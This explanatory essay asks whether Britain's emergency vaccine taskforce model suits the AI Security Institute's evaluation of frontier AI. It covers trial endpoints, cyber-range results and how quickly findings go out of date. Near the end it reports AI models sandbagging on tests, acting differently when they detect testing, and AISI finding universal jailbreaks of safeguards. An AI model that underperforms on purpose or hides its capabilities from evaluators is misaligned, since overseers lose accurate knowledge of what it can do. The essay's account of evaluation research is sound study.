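# Whether emergency mission taskforces suit building government capacity to evaluate frontier AI

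## What vaccine taskforces and government AI evaluators do

A mission taskforce is a temporary government unit with one goal, special powers and direct access to a head of government. A standing body is a public organisation with recurring work and no planned closure, such as a medicines regulator or a tax office. In 2020 Britain and the United States each set up a mission taskforce to obtain COVID-19 vaccines, and both countries were vaccinating people by the end of the year. In 2023 the British government set up another taskforce to find out what frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) can do and what harm it could cause. That taskforce is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no closing date and continues testing because companies keep building new models.

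In *Learnings from the vaccines taskforce*, Carroll, Van Tam and colleagues (2024) define a taskforce fairly strictly, as a unit that concentrates on a few specific goals and has only a short time to reach them. Three of the five authors worked in the British vaccine effort. They think "task and finish force" would be a more accurate name, and they warn against "taskforcification", the assumption that a taskforce is always the right structure. In their view, a taskforce is likely to suit new or unusual problems that no department already handles as routine. Testing frontier AI was certainly new in 2023, but it is now close to routine, so it fits their description less well.

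### The Vaccine Taskforce

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce (VTF) chose, funded and bought COVID-19 vaccines from 2020 to 2022. It was the idea of Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), counsel traced the idea to late March 2020, when the head of the BioIndustry Association, a biotechnology trade body, asked Vallance whether a taskforce could connect to central government.

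Until then the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) had led on vaccines, and Vallance worried that it had too much else to do. *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* (Jones, 2025) reproduces the message he sent on 24 March to Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser: "It can't all just sit in DHSC". Within a day Jones, director of science at the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, was helping to set up the new unit there. Her department already had close links to life-sciences companies. It also covered the whole United Kingdom, which mattered because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services. The Business Secretary, Alok Sharma, announced the taskforce on 17 April.

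The VTF soon ran short of senior leadership and of people who knew how companies make vaccines. In May the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, chose Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist with long experience in biotechnology, as its chair, and the Cabinet Secretary recruited Nick Elliott from the Ministry of Defence as its director general. Bingham led the steering group that set strategy, while Elliott was the "senior responsible owner", the official who answers for the delivery of a government programme.

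Johnson wrote to Bingham in June with her objectives, which the government then settled into three formal ones. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* lists them:

1. Secure access to promising vaccines for the UK population as quickly as possible.
2. Make provision for the international distribution of vaccines.
3. Strengthen the UK's capacity to develop, manufacture and supply vaccines, for this pandemic and for future ones.

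People usually remember only the first of these objectives, which is the one with an obvious end. The third, preparing for future pandemics, has no clear point of completion, and the government's reviewers treated it as longer-term work and largely left it to a separate assessment. Even the VTF, the model taskforce, therefore had some open-ended work, which passed to other parts of government when it closed in autumn 2022.

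Four directorates did the work: commercial, programmes, strategy and international. The commercial directorate negotiated agreements with manufacturers, with specialists on loan from UK Government Investments, a Treasury-owned body that handles complicated transactions. The programmes directorate oversaw the day-to-day delivery of those agreements. Six workstreams spanned the directorates: procurement; trials, testing and regulation; manufacturing and supply; deployment; international cooperation; and industrial legacy, which meant keeping new factories and partnerships useful after the emergency.

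The VTF had a small staff for the size of its budget. It agreed a £5.2 billion programme with the Treasury in July 2020, and Carroll and colleagues put its staff at about 180 when the first vaccine arrived and almost 250 at its peak. The UK government's online notice *VTF objectives and membership of the steering group* gives 270 for September 2021, so the peak may have been a little higher. Civil servants worked with contractors and secondees, staff lent to government by outside employers for a fixed period.

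Jones stresses that the VTF was never independent of government, despite its reputation for standing apart from Whitehall. It reported to ministers, and every investment proposal needed a full business case. A panel of four ministers, from health, business, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, took the key spending decisions. Its pace was unusual, though. Officials fast-tracked existing approvals where they could, and the business department was allowed to spend more without asking the Treasury.

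By mid-November 2020 the VTF had outline agreements for seven vaccines, chosen from around 200 candidates worldwide. On 8 December a patient received the Western world's first approved dose outside a clinical trial. Companies and universities developed the vaccines, and the National Health Service gave the injections. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective, and Carroll and colleagues stress that the VTF was "never involved in the adjudication of safety or effectiveness". So a permanent regulator remained responsible for the part of the vaccine effort that most resembles AI evaluation, an outside check on a company's product.

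### Operation Warp Speed

The American counterpart was Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense that began in spring 2020. It aimed to speed up the development, manufacture and distribution of vaccines until the country had enough for every adult. The GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, records agreements with six vaccine companies and more than 673 million doses acquired by September 2021, enough to fully vaccinate 373 million people. The GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how officials spread the risk by backing vaccines that provoke an immune response in different ways, much as the British did. The American programme had a wider remit than the British one because it also distributed doses to the states, and the armed forces helped it. It was also temporary, and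 the two departments dissolved the partnership by the end of 2021.

### How a government tests an AI model

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, what harm it could cause and how well its safeguards hold. Developers evaluate their own models. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government policy paper that set out AISI's purpose, argues that a state body should evaluate them too, because nobody outside the companies could verify their results and because some tests involve national security and need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

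To test a model, an evaluator's staff first need the developer to give them access, preferably before the public can use it. Testing at that stage is called pre-deployment testing. In Britain, developers share models voluntarily, because AISI has no legal power to compel them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* that these two leading developers might withhold new models.

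Next the testers choose what to look for. The 2023 policy paper names four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that could help someone commit cyber crime, carry out dangerous biology or chemistry, or acquire weapons;
- effects on society, such as manipulation, biased outputs and damage to privacy;
- the strength of the system's own safeguards and security;
- loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene.

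In biology, evaluators assess how much a model lowers the barriers for a person who wants to cause harm. In cyber security, they can have the model attack a target and see how far it gets, which makes this area the easiest for outsiders to follow.

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good example. The security blog AppSec Adventures summarised the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). One set of tasks consisted of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

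The testers also put the model into a cyber range, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as a simulated network of machines and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into a chain of attack steps. This one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

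These ranges have no active defenders, and the tests do not penalize a model for setting off alerts. A minister can conclude from the result that the model can take over a weakly defended network on its own. The test does not show how the model would perform against a bank with a competent security team.

Testers also attack the safeguards, trying to get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that same spring included such an assessment alongside the benchmarks and ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. An evaluator's findings go out of date about as fast as companies release models, so the testers then had another model's abilities to explain to the government.

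The results go mainly to the developer and to the government. The developer can repair the weaknesses found in its safeguards, and ministers and officials learn what to expect from AI. Findings can reach the top of government quickly because Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI), is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. AISI also shares some findings with allied governments and publishes some. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of work, was its first public analysis of trends across the models it had tested.

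Unlike the medicines agency, AISI does not approve models. The 2023 policy paper says that the institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system as "safe" and takes no responsibility for release decisions. The medicines agency could have refused to approve a vaccine, which would have left the VTF with nothing to supply. If AISI finds a serious danger, it can report it, but the developer still decides what to do.

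The United States has a similar testing centre, CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2024 the British and American institutes announced a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### How Britain turned a taskforce into an AI evaluator

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system trained on very large data sets. The UK government committed an initial £100 million in April 2023, and on 18 June it named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, as chair. The press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described the unit as modelled on the success of the VTF and "operating with the same agility and delegated authority". Hogarth would report directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the Technology Secretary. The taskforce would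 combine expertise from government, industry and academia. AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models.

At that stage the taskforce's job was rather loosely defined. Ministers wanted it to research AI safety and to help build Britain's own capabilities in foundation models. By September its purpose had narrowed. In the progress report that announced its new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. It also had a deadline, because Britain was to host the first international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. For a few months, then, the unit had something like the VTF's urgency, although the summit was a deadline for showing work rather than completing it.

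In November the government announced the AI Safety Institute as the next step. Its mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, has no end point. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

The June 2023 announcement of the AI unit named speed and delegated authority. It also described other features the VTF had: an outside chair with a background in venture capital, a line to the Prime Minister, a mixture of officials and outside experts, and money committed at the start. Delegated authority is the hardest of these features to establish. For the VTF it meant, among other things, higher spending limits for the business department. The press release gave no equivalent figure for the AI unit. Three months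 later the Frontier AI Taskforce, which described itself as "a start-up inside government", reported that its spending was subject to the same Treasury controls as any other departmental expenditure.

Ministers left other features of the VTF out of the announcement. They named no endpoint, meaning a result defined in advance that would show the task was finished. They did not describe a portfolio of bets, funded together because nobody knows which will succeed, or say when or how the taskforce would close. These omissions may have been sensible, since a vaccine programme can end with a protected population, while an AI evaluator always has another model to test. But the VTF had its speed and freedom for a job that most people expected to be over within a few years, and it is not obvious that a body with open-ended work could have the same. It is therefore unclear which of the VTF's features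 would suit such work, among its clear endpoint, portfolio of bets, outside specialists, fast spending, political authority and planned closure.

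## How far the taskforce form explains the vaccine success

Ministers copied the Vaccine Taskforce for AI because they believed it had worked. Britain got vaccines early, but it had advantages in 2020 besides the taskforce. Oxford University was already developing a vaccine, the medicines regulator worked fast, and the National Health Service could reach almost everyone. If those advantages explain most of the result, a new taskforce with the same features might still achieve little.

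### What the VTF achieved

In *From Wartime to Peacetime*, a public lecture at Oxford, Bingham (2021) recalled that the VTF agreed outline terms with vaccine companies in July and August 2020. Britain was the first country to sign contracts for the Pfizer/BioNTech and Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccines. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing transcript, *14 January 2025* (2025), dates the approval of the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine to 2 December, six days before the first injection.

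Baroness Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, which summarises the inquiry's findings on vaccines and drugs, reports about 132 million vaccinations in 2021, the largest such programme in British history. By July, almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose, as had about 90% in Scotland and Wales and nearly 82% in Northern Ireland. Civil Service World's *We were at a disadvantage in terms of buying power* lists 367 million doses of seven vaccines ordered by the VTF, more than five for every resident. The VTF deliberately ordered far more than the country needed as insurance against failures, so the size of the order is a poor measure of its performance.

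Estimates of lives saved are much less certain. Carroll and colleagues give a figure of more than 123,000. Hallett cites an estimate of almost 450,000 in England, among people aged 25 or older, and more than 25,000 in Scotland, up to March 2023. She does not name the study it comes from, and neither she nor Carroll and colleagues explain the method behind their figures. Researchers have to estimate how many people would have died without vaccines and subtract the deaths that occurred, so the result depends heavily on their assumptions and the period they choose. Carroll and colleagues do not state their period, and a difference in periods may explain much of the gap.

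Both figures measure the effect of vaccination, and the effect of the taskforce must be smaller. Without the VTF, Britain would still have bought vaccines, perhaps through the health department or through the European Union's joint scheme, which Bingham says Britain could have joined. The VTF can take credit only for the lives saved because doses arrived sooner, or in greater numbers, than they otherwise would have. Neither Hallett nor Carroll and colleagues estimate how many lives that was. It could be many, because the first doses arrived in the winter of 2020–21, when the epidemic was near its worst and a few weeks mattered a great deal.

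The VTF's other two objectives get less attention. It helped to design COVAX, the international scheme to supply poorer countries, and supported the government in pledging £500 million and 100 million doses. Its preparations for future pandemics included a registry of more than 500,000 volunteers for vaccine trials and expanded plans for a national vaccine manufacturing centre. In *Westminster Reflections*, the MP Sir Bernard Jenkin regrets that the government later let the registry lapse and sold the centre.

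### The insiders' explanation

The fullest accounts of why the VTF worked come from people who created it or worked in it. Carroll and colleagues attribute its success to its mission, team, attitude to risk and governance. The VTF's leaders kept returning to its written objectives, which let staff make more decisions themselves. Managers chose people for how they worked as well as for what they knew, and acted quickly when someone did not suit a role. Staff mapped risks across 24 projects and prepared for them. A separate assurance team handled much of the reporting that large public investments require, so everyone else could do their own jobs.

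Bingham gives more of the credit to officials and ministers. She harshly criticises the civil service in general, which she thinks lacks scientific skills and fears blame. But her list of what the government did right begins with Nick Elliott, the VTF's director general, and the experienced officials he hired. It also includes the personal mandate she had sought from the Prime Minister and the single committee of Cabinet ministers that approved spending.

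Vallance (2021), in *Key features of the Vaccines Task Force*, a short note that he called "a personal view", lists seven features:

- experts from outside government, working inside an existing department that could quickly arrange their contracts and computers;
- a willingness to invest even though every project might fail;
- procurement that officials planned together with research and manufacturing from the beginning;
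- a clear and measurable objective;
- one person in charge, answerable to the Prime Minister, with very few committees;
- close work with companies, including help with regulation, trials and manufacturing;
- attention to the long-term legacy.

All three accounts include outside specialists, money committed before anyone knew the results, and the Prime Minister's backing. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the accounts are not independent. Vallance proposed the VTF, Bingham chaired it, and Carroll's co-authors include its programme director and its chief clinical adviser. These people probably formed their views partly by talking to one another.

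Carroll and colleagues identified their success factors by discussion and conclude that each one was necessary, but a single success cannot establish that. Finding out whether the VTF needed its flat structure, for instance, would require looking at similar units with steeper hierarchies. Vallance noted that some of his seven features already appeared in a 2018 paper on "how to run a mission" by the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister. The VTF may have confirmed a theory that government advisers already held, or Vallance may have noticed the features he expected to see.

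The VTF's early history offers a slightly better test. In her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Bingham describes the original team of March 2020 as a small group of civil servants with little knowledge of the pharmaceutical industry and no close relationships with vaccine companies. That team was already a separate unit with a defined job. Specialists joined after May, and within six weeks the VTF had a procurement strategy and was narrowing down the candidates. This suggests that the specialists mattered more than having a separate unit. But Bingham is describing her predecessors and may understate what they achieved. The government signed terms with AstraZeneca in May, the month she arrived, so the civil servants had probably done much of the work on one of the most important deals.

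### What official reviewers found

According to Jenkin, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, began work on the VTF in July 2020. Bingham thought the auditors knew too little about vaccines and took up too much time. After a dispute between her and the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, the government agreed to appoint an outside reviewer, Sir Richard Sykes. He was very positive about the VTF, though he thought it could have done more with human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. When the audit began, no vaccine had finished its trials, so the auditors could check whether the VTF was making sensible decisions but could not explain its later success.

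Hallett had the advantage of hindsight when she published her findings in April 2026. She attributes the success to six things:

- decades of research around the world, including work on mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions that cells use to make a viral protein;
- Britain's strength in science and clinical research;
- existing groups of experts such as the UK Vaccine Network;
- the temporary taskforces, above all the VTF;
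- the government's willingness to pay for vaccines that might fail;
- the flexible approach of the medicines regulator.

Hallett does not rank these causes or estimate how much each contributed. In a written statement to Parliament, *Thursday 16th April 2026*, the Prime Minister credited the life sciences industry, the health services of the four nations and their staff (Starmer, 2026). Hallett is more independent than the VTF's leaders and also heard from critics, but she had to rely partly on those leaders for evidence about the VTF's inner workings, and Vallance's note was one of the exhibits.

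For the next pandemic, she wants the government to be ready to set up specialist taskforces quickly. She also recommends a permanent panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the country's preparedness, and continued investment in research and manufacturing. On this view, a well-prepared state can call on a taskforce in an emergency, and the taskforce works because permanent institutions have maintained the necessary skills.

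### Science, the regulator and luck

A new vaccine usually takes 10 to 20 years to develop, but researchers had done much of the slow work before 2020. Oxford's Jenner Institute had worked on MERS, which is caused by another coronavirus, and used that experience to design and develop its COVID-19 vaccine in 65 days. Many mRNA vaccines began as attempts to treat cancer. No taskforce was responsible for any of this. A government that sets up a unit in a younger field, such as AI, cannot assume that the underlying science is ready for use.

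The first injections, however, used the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine, which companies in the United States and Germany had developed, so Oxford's head start does not explain them. Boris Johnson had told Bingham that he hoped the first successful vaccine would "have a British flag on it". She replied that her task was to find a safe and effective vaccine wherever it came from, according to her evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The VTF's early contract with a foreign supplier is therefore some of the best evidence that the taskforce made a difference.

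The contract would have been of little use in early December without a quick decision from the regulator. The medicines agency was a permanent body with experienced staff, and it adapted to the emergency by examining data as they came in instead of waiting for a complete file. It approved the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine before its European counterpart did. The NHS also needed time to organise the injections, and it had months to prepare because the VTF had agreed terms with suppliers in the summer.

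In remarks that appear in Newswav's *Covid inquiry*, Hallett identified Britain's lack of manufacturing capacity as a weakness. The government had granted £65 million to a national vaccine manufacturing centre in 2018, but witnesses described a "very considerable amount of dithering". The VTF had to pay for extra production capacity while it was still choosing vaccines. So British science alone would not have been enough, and someone had to correct an existing failure quickly.

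Luck also helped. Bingham says it was "sheer good luck" that the government could turn to Vallance, who had spent his career in vaccine and drug research. She also points out that the virus mutates slowly, which made it easier to develop a lasting vaccine. Both remarks are more believable because they reduce her share of the credit.

The VTF's results also look better than skill alone could explain. More than 95% of vaccine candidates had failed in the past, and Bingham recalls that experts gave any COVID-19 vaccine only a 15% chance of working. Yet she reports that all seven of the VTF's choices proved safe and effective. If each had faced the historical odds independently, the chance of seven successes would have been less than one in a billion. Her team surely chose better than at random, and some candidates elsewhere failed. But the most likely explanation is that the virus was an easier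 target than experts had feared, which would have helped every good vaccine. In that case, ordering vaccines early may have been the VTF's main contribution, rather than choosing them well.

### Other emergency programmes

The European Union bought vaccines jointly for its member states and had far more buying power than Britain. Yet by about the end of January 2021, Britain was well ahead of the EU, with more than 9 million people having received a first dose. At the time, Bingham herself attributed this lead to work that began before the VTF existed. She told BBC radio that companies had started to scale up production of the Oxford vaccine in February 2020, voluntarily and without contracts, and that this "ultimately made the difference".

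The EU also had to satisfy many governments, while a panel of four British ministers could approve a purchase. An ordinary British department, buying for one country, might have moved faster than the EU too. The UK-EU comparison is therefore better evidence for the speed of a single national buyer than for the taskforce form.

The United States, like Britain, succeeded with a temporary unit, Operation Warp Speed. This is weaker evidence for the taskforce form than an independent success would be, because the two programmes bought several of the same vaccines and benefited from the same science.

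Britain's Antivirals Taskforce is a closer comparison. The government set it up to find COVID-19 drugs that people could take at home, and it too had a chair from industry, Eddie Gray. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *31 January 2025* (2025), another hearing transcript, a lawyer summarises Gray's evidence that he was frustrated by how long it took to get funding for the drugs his taskforce had identified, and that the government approved a much smaller volume than he had recommended. The lawyer spoke for Clinically Vulnerable Families, a group with an interest in wider access to these drugs. But Sajid Javid, who became Health Secretary in June 2021, gave similar evidence, and said the Treasury was among those less interested in alternatives to vaccines.

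By then the vaccines were working, so ministers had less reason to pay heavily for antivirals. So the VTF's speed seems to have depended on how badly the government wanted vaccines. An AI evaluator that copies the VTF's structure could end up in Gray's position once ministers have more urgent problems.

One of the pandemic's greatest medical successes came from a clinical trial rather than a procurement unit with its own ministerial committee. Two Oxford professors led the RECOVERY trial, which had a clear question and many patients. It found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths from COVID-19. Hallett cites an estimate that the drug had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021.

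NHS Test and Trace also had emergency money and a leader from outside the civil service, the former telecoms executive Dido Harding. Hallett (2026), in *Module 5 Report*, puts spending on it at more than £25 billion, roughly five times what the Treasury had agreed for the VTF programme in July 2020. In November 2026 she judged the country's testing, tracing and isolation measures badly prepared and costly, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*.

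Test and Trace was not to blame for all of this. A shortage of coordinated laboratory capacity had already stopped most community testing by March 2020, before the service existed, and people who had to isolate got too little financial and practical support. The service's job was also harder to complete than the VTF's. It had to process tests every day, and the results were useful only if people then stayed at home. In both respects, AI evaluation is closer to Test and Trace than to buying vaccines.

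A government that buys quickly without enough expertise can waste a lot of money. Hallett found that the British authorities spent about £14.9 billion on emergency purchases of personal protective equipment, such as masks and gowns, and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Officials received a flood of offers and had no adequate guide to what to buy. They also created a priority lane that favoured some suppliers with government connections, although Hallett found no evidence of corruption.

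The VTF also had to choose quickly among many products, but its specialists had spent decades in the industry and knew the companies. Their experience probably explains much of the difference. The vaccine market was also easier to judge because each product had to pass clinical trials before anyone could use it.

### What so few cases can show

These cases show that a taskforce with an outside chair can still struggle to get money, as Gray's did, that a huge emergency budget does not guarantee a good service, and that an emergency response can succeed without a taskforce.

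The available comparisons cannot show how much the taskforce form contributed to the success of the Vaccine Taskforce (VTF). The VTF had six features that a government might copy, and since each can be present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations. The pandemic offers only a handful of programmes to compare, and these also differed in their science, their markets and the urgency that ministers felt. The choice of what to study is also biased towards successes, because the VTF's success inspired lectures and articles, while similar units that achieved little are easy to forget.

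Even if the taskforce form deserved most of the credit, Jenkin suggests that the vaccine programme was an unusual case. Lockdowns cost so much that even a small chance of a vaccine justified heavy spending, and he finds it hard to think of another government programme with such large benefits to society. He still thinks that project managers elsewhere should have more freedom and that outside experts should scrutinise technical programmes.

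That more modest lesson has better support, because some features of the taskforce can be linked to specific results. Specialists who knew the companies could narrow down a long list of vaccine candidates in weeks. Early agreements gave the NHS time to prepare. A feature with a traceable effect is more worth copying than one that merely appears on several lists of success factors.

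## Clear endpoints and what an AI evaluator can measure

Vallance counted a clear and measurable objective among the features that made the VTF work. Such an objective was unusually easy to specify for vaccines, because researchers define a clinical trial's endpoint before it begins and a regulator can say in advance how good the result must be. Many of an AI evaluator's individual tests also have a clear pass or fail, but getting that result rarely completes the evaluator's work.

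### How a vaccine trial reaches an answer

In June 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, told companies that a COVID-19 vaccine should cut the risk of disease by at least 50% compared with a placebo. The statistical uncertainty should also be small enough that the true reduction was unlikely to be below 30%. The World Health Organization adopted a similar 50% minimum.

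The Pfizer/BioNTech trial shows how such a threshold works. Researchers randomly assigned about 43,000 volunteers to receive two injections, three weeks apart, of either the vaccine or a placebo. The main endpoint was symptomatic COVID-19, confirmed by a positive test, that began at least seven days after the second injection. Fernando Polack and colleagues published the result that December in *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine*. Among volunteers with no sign of an earlier infection, 8 of 18,198 in the vaccine group fell ill, compared with 162 of 18,325 in the placebo group.

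Efficacy is the proportion by which a vaccine reduces the risk:

efficacy = 1 − (risk with vaccine ÷ risk with placebo)

= 1 − (8/18,198) ÷ (162/18,325) ≈ 0.95, or 95%

Because the groups were almost the same size, 1 − 8/162 gives practically the same answer. The researchers put the plausible range at 90% to 98%, and even the low end was far above the FDA's minimum.

The companies had also decided beforehand to do the final analysis at 164 cases, and the vaccine would pass if no more than 53 of those were in the vaccine group. They planned a first look at 32 cases, when 15 or more in the vaccine group would have meant that the trial was probably futile, but they later skipped it and first examined the data at 94 cases. Setting these rules in advance kept the companies from stopping at a lucky moment or continuing until the results improved.

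The 162 cases in the placebo group also showed that the virus was circulating and that the volunteers were being exposed to it. Without that group, the eight cases among the vaccinated could have meant either that the vaccine worked or that there was little virus around that autumn.

A threshold agreed in advance can let officials make a decision while scientists still disagree about the results. In November 2020 Oxford and AstraZeneca reported that their vaccine had 62% efficacy in volunteers who received two full doses, and 90% in a smaller group who received a half dose first because of a measuring error. Scientists argued for months about whether the 90% was real, but officials did not have to wait for the answer because 62% was enough. The German company CureVac's vaccine fell short in 2021, with only 48% efficacy. A few months later the company withdrew its application for European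 approval and turned to a newer design.

Once a vaccine was approved, a government could count doses, which also made it easy to see when production was late. Ministers had hoped for up to 30 million doses of the Oxford vaccine by September 2020, but in November Bingham told MPs to expect about 4 million by the end of the year.

The trial result, though, covered only a few months and the variants then in circulation. Nick Andrews and colleagues reported in 2022 that two Pfizer/BioNTech doses were about 65% effective against symptomatic illness from the Omicron variant in England after two to four weeks, but only about 9% after 25 weeks. So vaccine results go out of date too, and boosters became recurring work. But the first result lasted long enough for Britain to vaccinate most adults, which was the VTF's main job.

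### What AISI counts

The AI Security Institute (AISI) now describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. This is as open-ended as its original mission, but its tests are often precise. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on AISI's work with more than 30 AI systems. Staff usually had each model attempt each task ten times and averaged the success rates.

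In biology and chemistry, the staff used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, and had people with doctorates answer them for comparison. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models beat them by up to 60%. The staff also had models write laboratory instructions and scored them from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 meant an essential component was missing. They checked some of the instructions in a real laboratory.

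One of the institute's studies is fairly close to a vaccine trial because, like the Pfizer/BioNTech trial, it used a comparison group to measure how much difference the product made. Non-experts tried to write instructions for recovering a virus, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The odds of producing a workable version were 4.7 times as high for those with a model, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. Vaccine results could be judged against a 50% rule, but no government has said what odds would be too high for a model to go on sale.

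### How quickly results expire

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models that companies released up to October 2025. The AI Security Institute said the best models at that time still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyber attacks. In one simulated network with nine stages, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three but seldom the other two. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had taken over a different simulated network, The Last Ones. A minister relying on the earlier finding would have been badly out of date within about six months.

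AISI also tracks a "time horizon", the length of cyber task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a reliability of 80%. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. That revision raised the implied growth over a year from about 2.8 times to almost six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

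By then the tests were becoming too easy to measure what the models could do. The longest task would take a person 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can still calculate a time horizon only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for the calculation to work. So the published figure is useful for comparing models but understates what each can do.

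A result can also become outdated without a new model, because an AI developer can change a model and keep its name, unlike a vaccine manufacturer, which has to keep making the product that passed the trial. When AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", that no model had solved before. Better tools have a similar effect. In an earlier experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around one model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

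Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it to stay difficult for longer than earlier ranges, where the builders had left a weak route for the model to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find its own way in. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design.

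Two OpenAI models solved the range the first time AISI used it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

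The result has important limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies for the public. A setup error also gave them more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The range had automated defences but no security team watching it, and it was smaller than most company networks. The result suggests that these models can work their way through a reasonably well-built network if nobody is there to stop them.

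The Zero Energy range can no longer separate the strongest models by success rate, but it can still separate them by the time and money they need. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for each success, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI is already planning a new version, which will test breaking in from outside separately from moving around once inside.

Other testers have the same problem. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' offensive cyber skills, describes its benchmark in *FrontierCyber*. It found that models had close to perfect scores on many established tests, so it moved to real phones, databases and networks with their normal defences. Real systems may stay difficult for longer because their owners keep improving them, but those improvements would also make it harder to compare scores from different years.

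### Why a failed attack proves little

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are harder to interpret than GPT-6.2 Astra's successes. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given too little time or poor instructions. Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

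Chance also affects test results. If a model's true success rate on a task were 26%, it would still fail ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ten failures therefore cannot rule out a success rate of one in five, which would be more than enough for a criminal who can try a thousand times. More attempts would narrow the range of plausible success rates, but only for the tools and instructions that the testers used.

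A model might also hide what it can do by deliberately doing badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to. To find out whether they do it unprompted, its staff ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of past tests. The monitor found no written reasoning by models about doing badly on purpose, although in a few cases models identified that they were being tested and acted differently.

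Zero cases in 2,700 would mean a true rate below roughly one in 900 if the monitor never missed a case, but nobody knows how often it misses one. The institute found that such monitors become less accurate on harder tasks, partly because honest mistakes look like deliberate ones. It also accepts that models may be sandbagging in ways it cannot detect. In the vaccine trial, by contrast, the placebo group showed how many infections the researchers could expect to find.

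Tests of safeguards are easier to interpret, because so far the attackers have always succeeded. The AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets a model to answer many different kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. However, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's defences against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another system released six months later. That is an improvement, but it would hardly delay a determined attacker.

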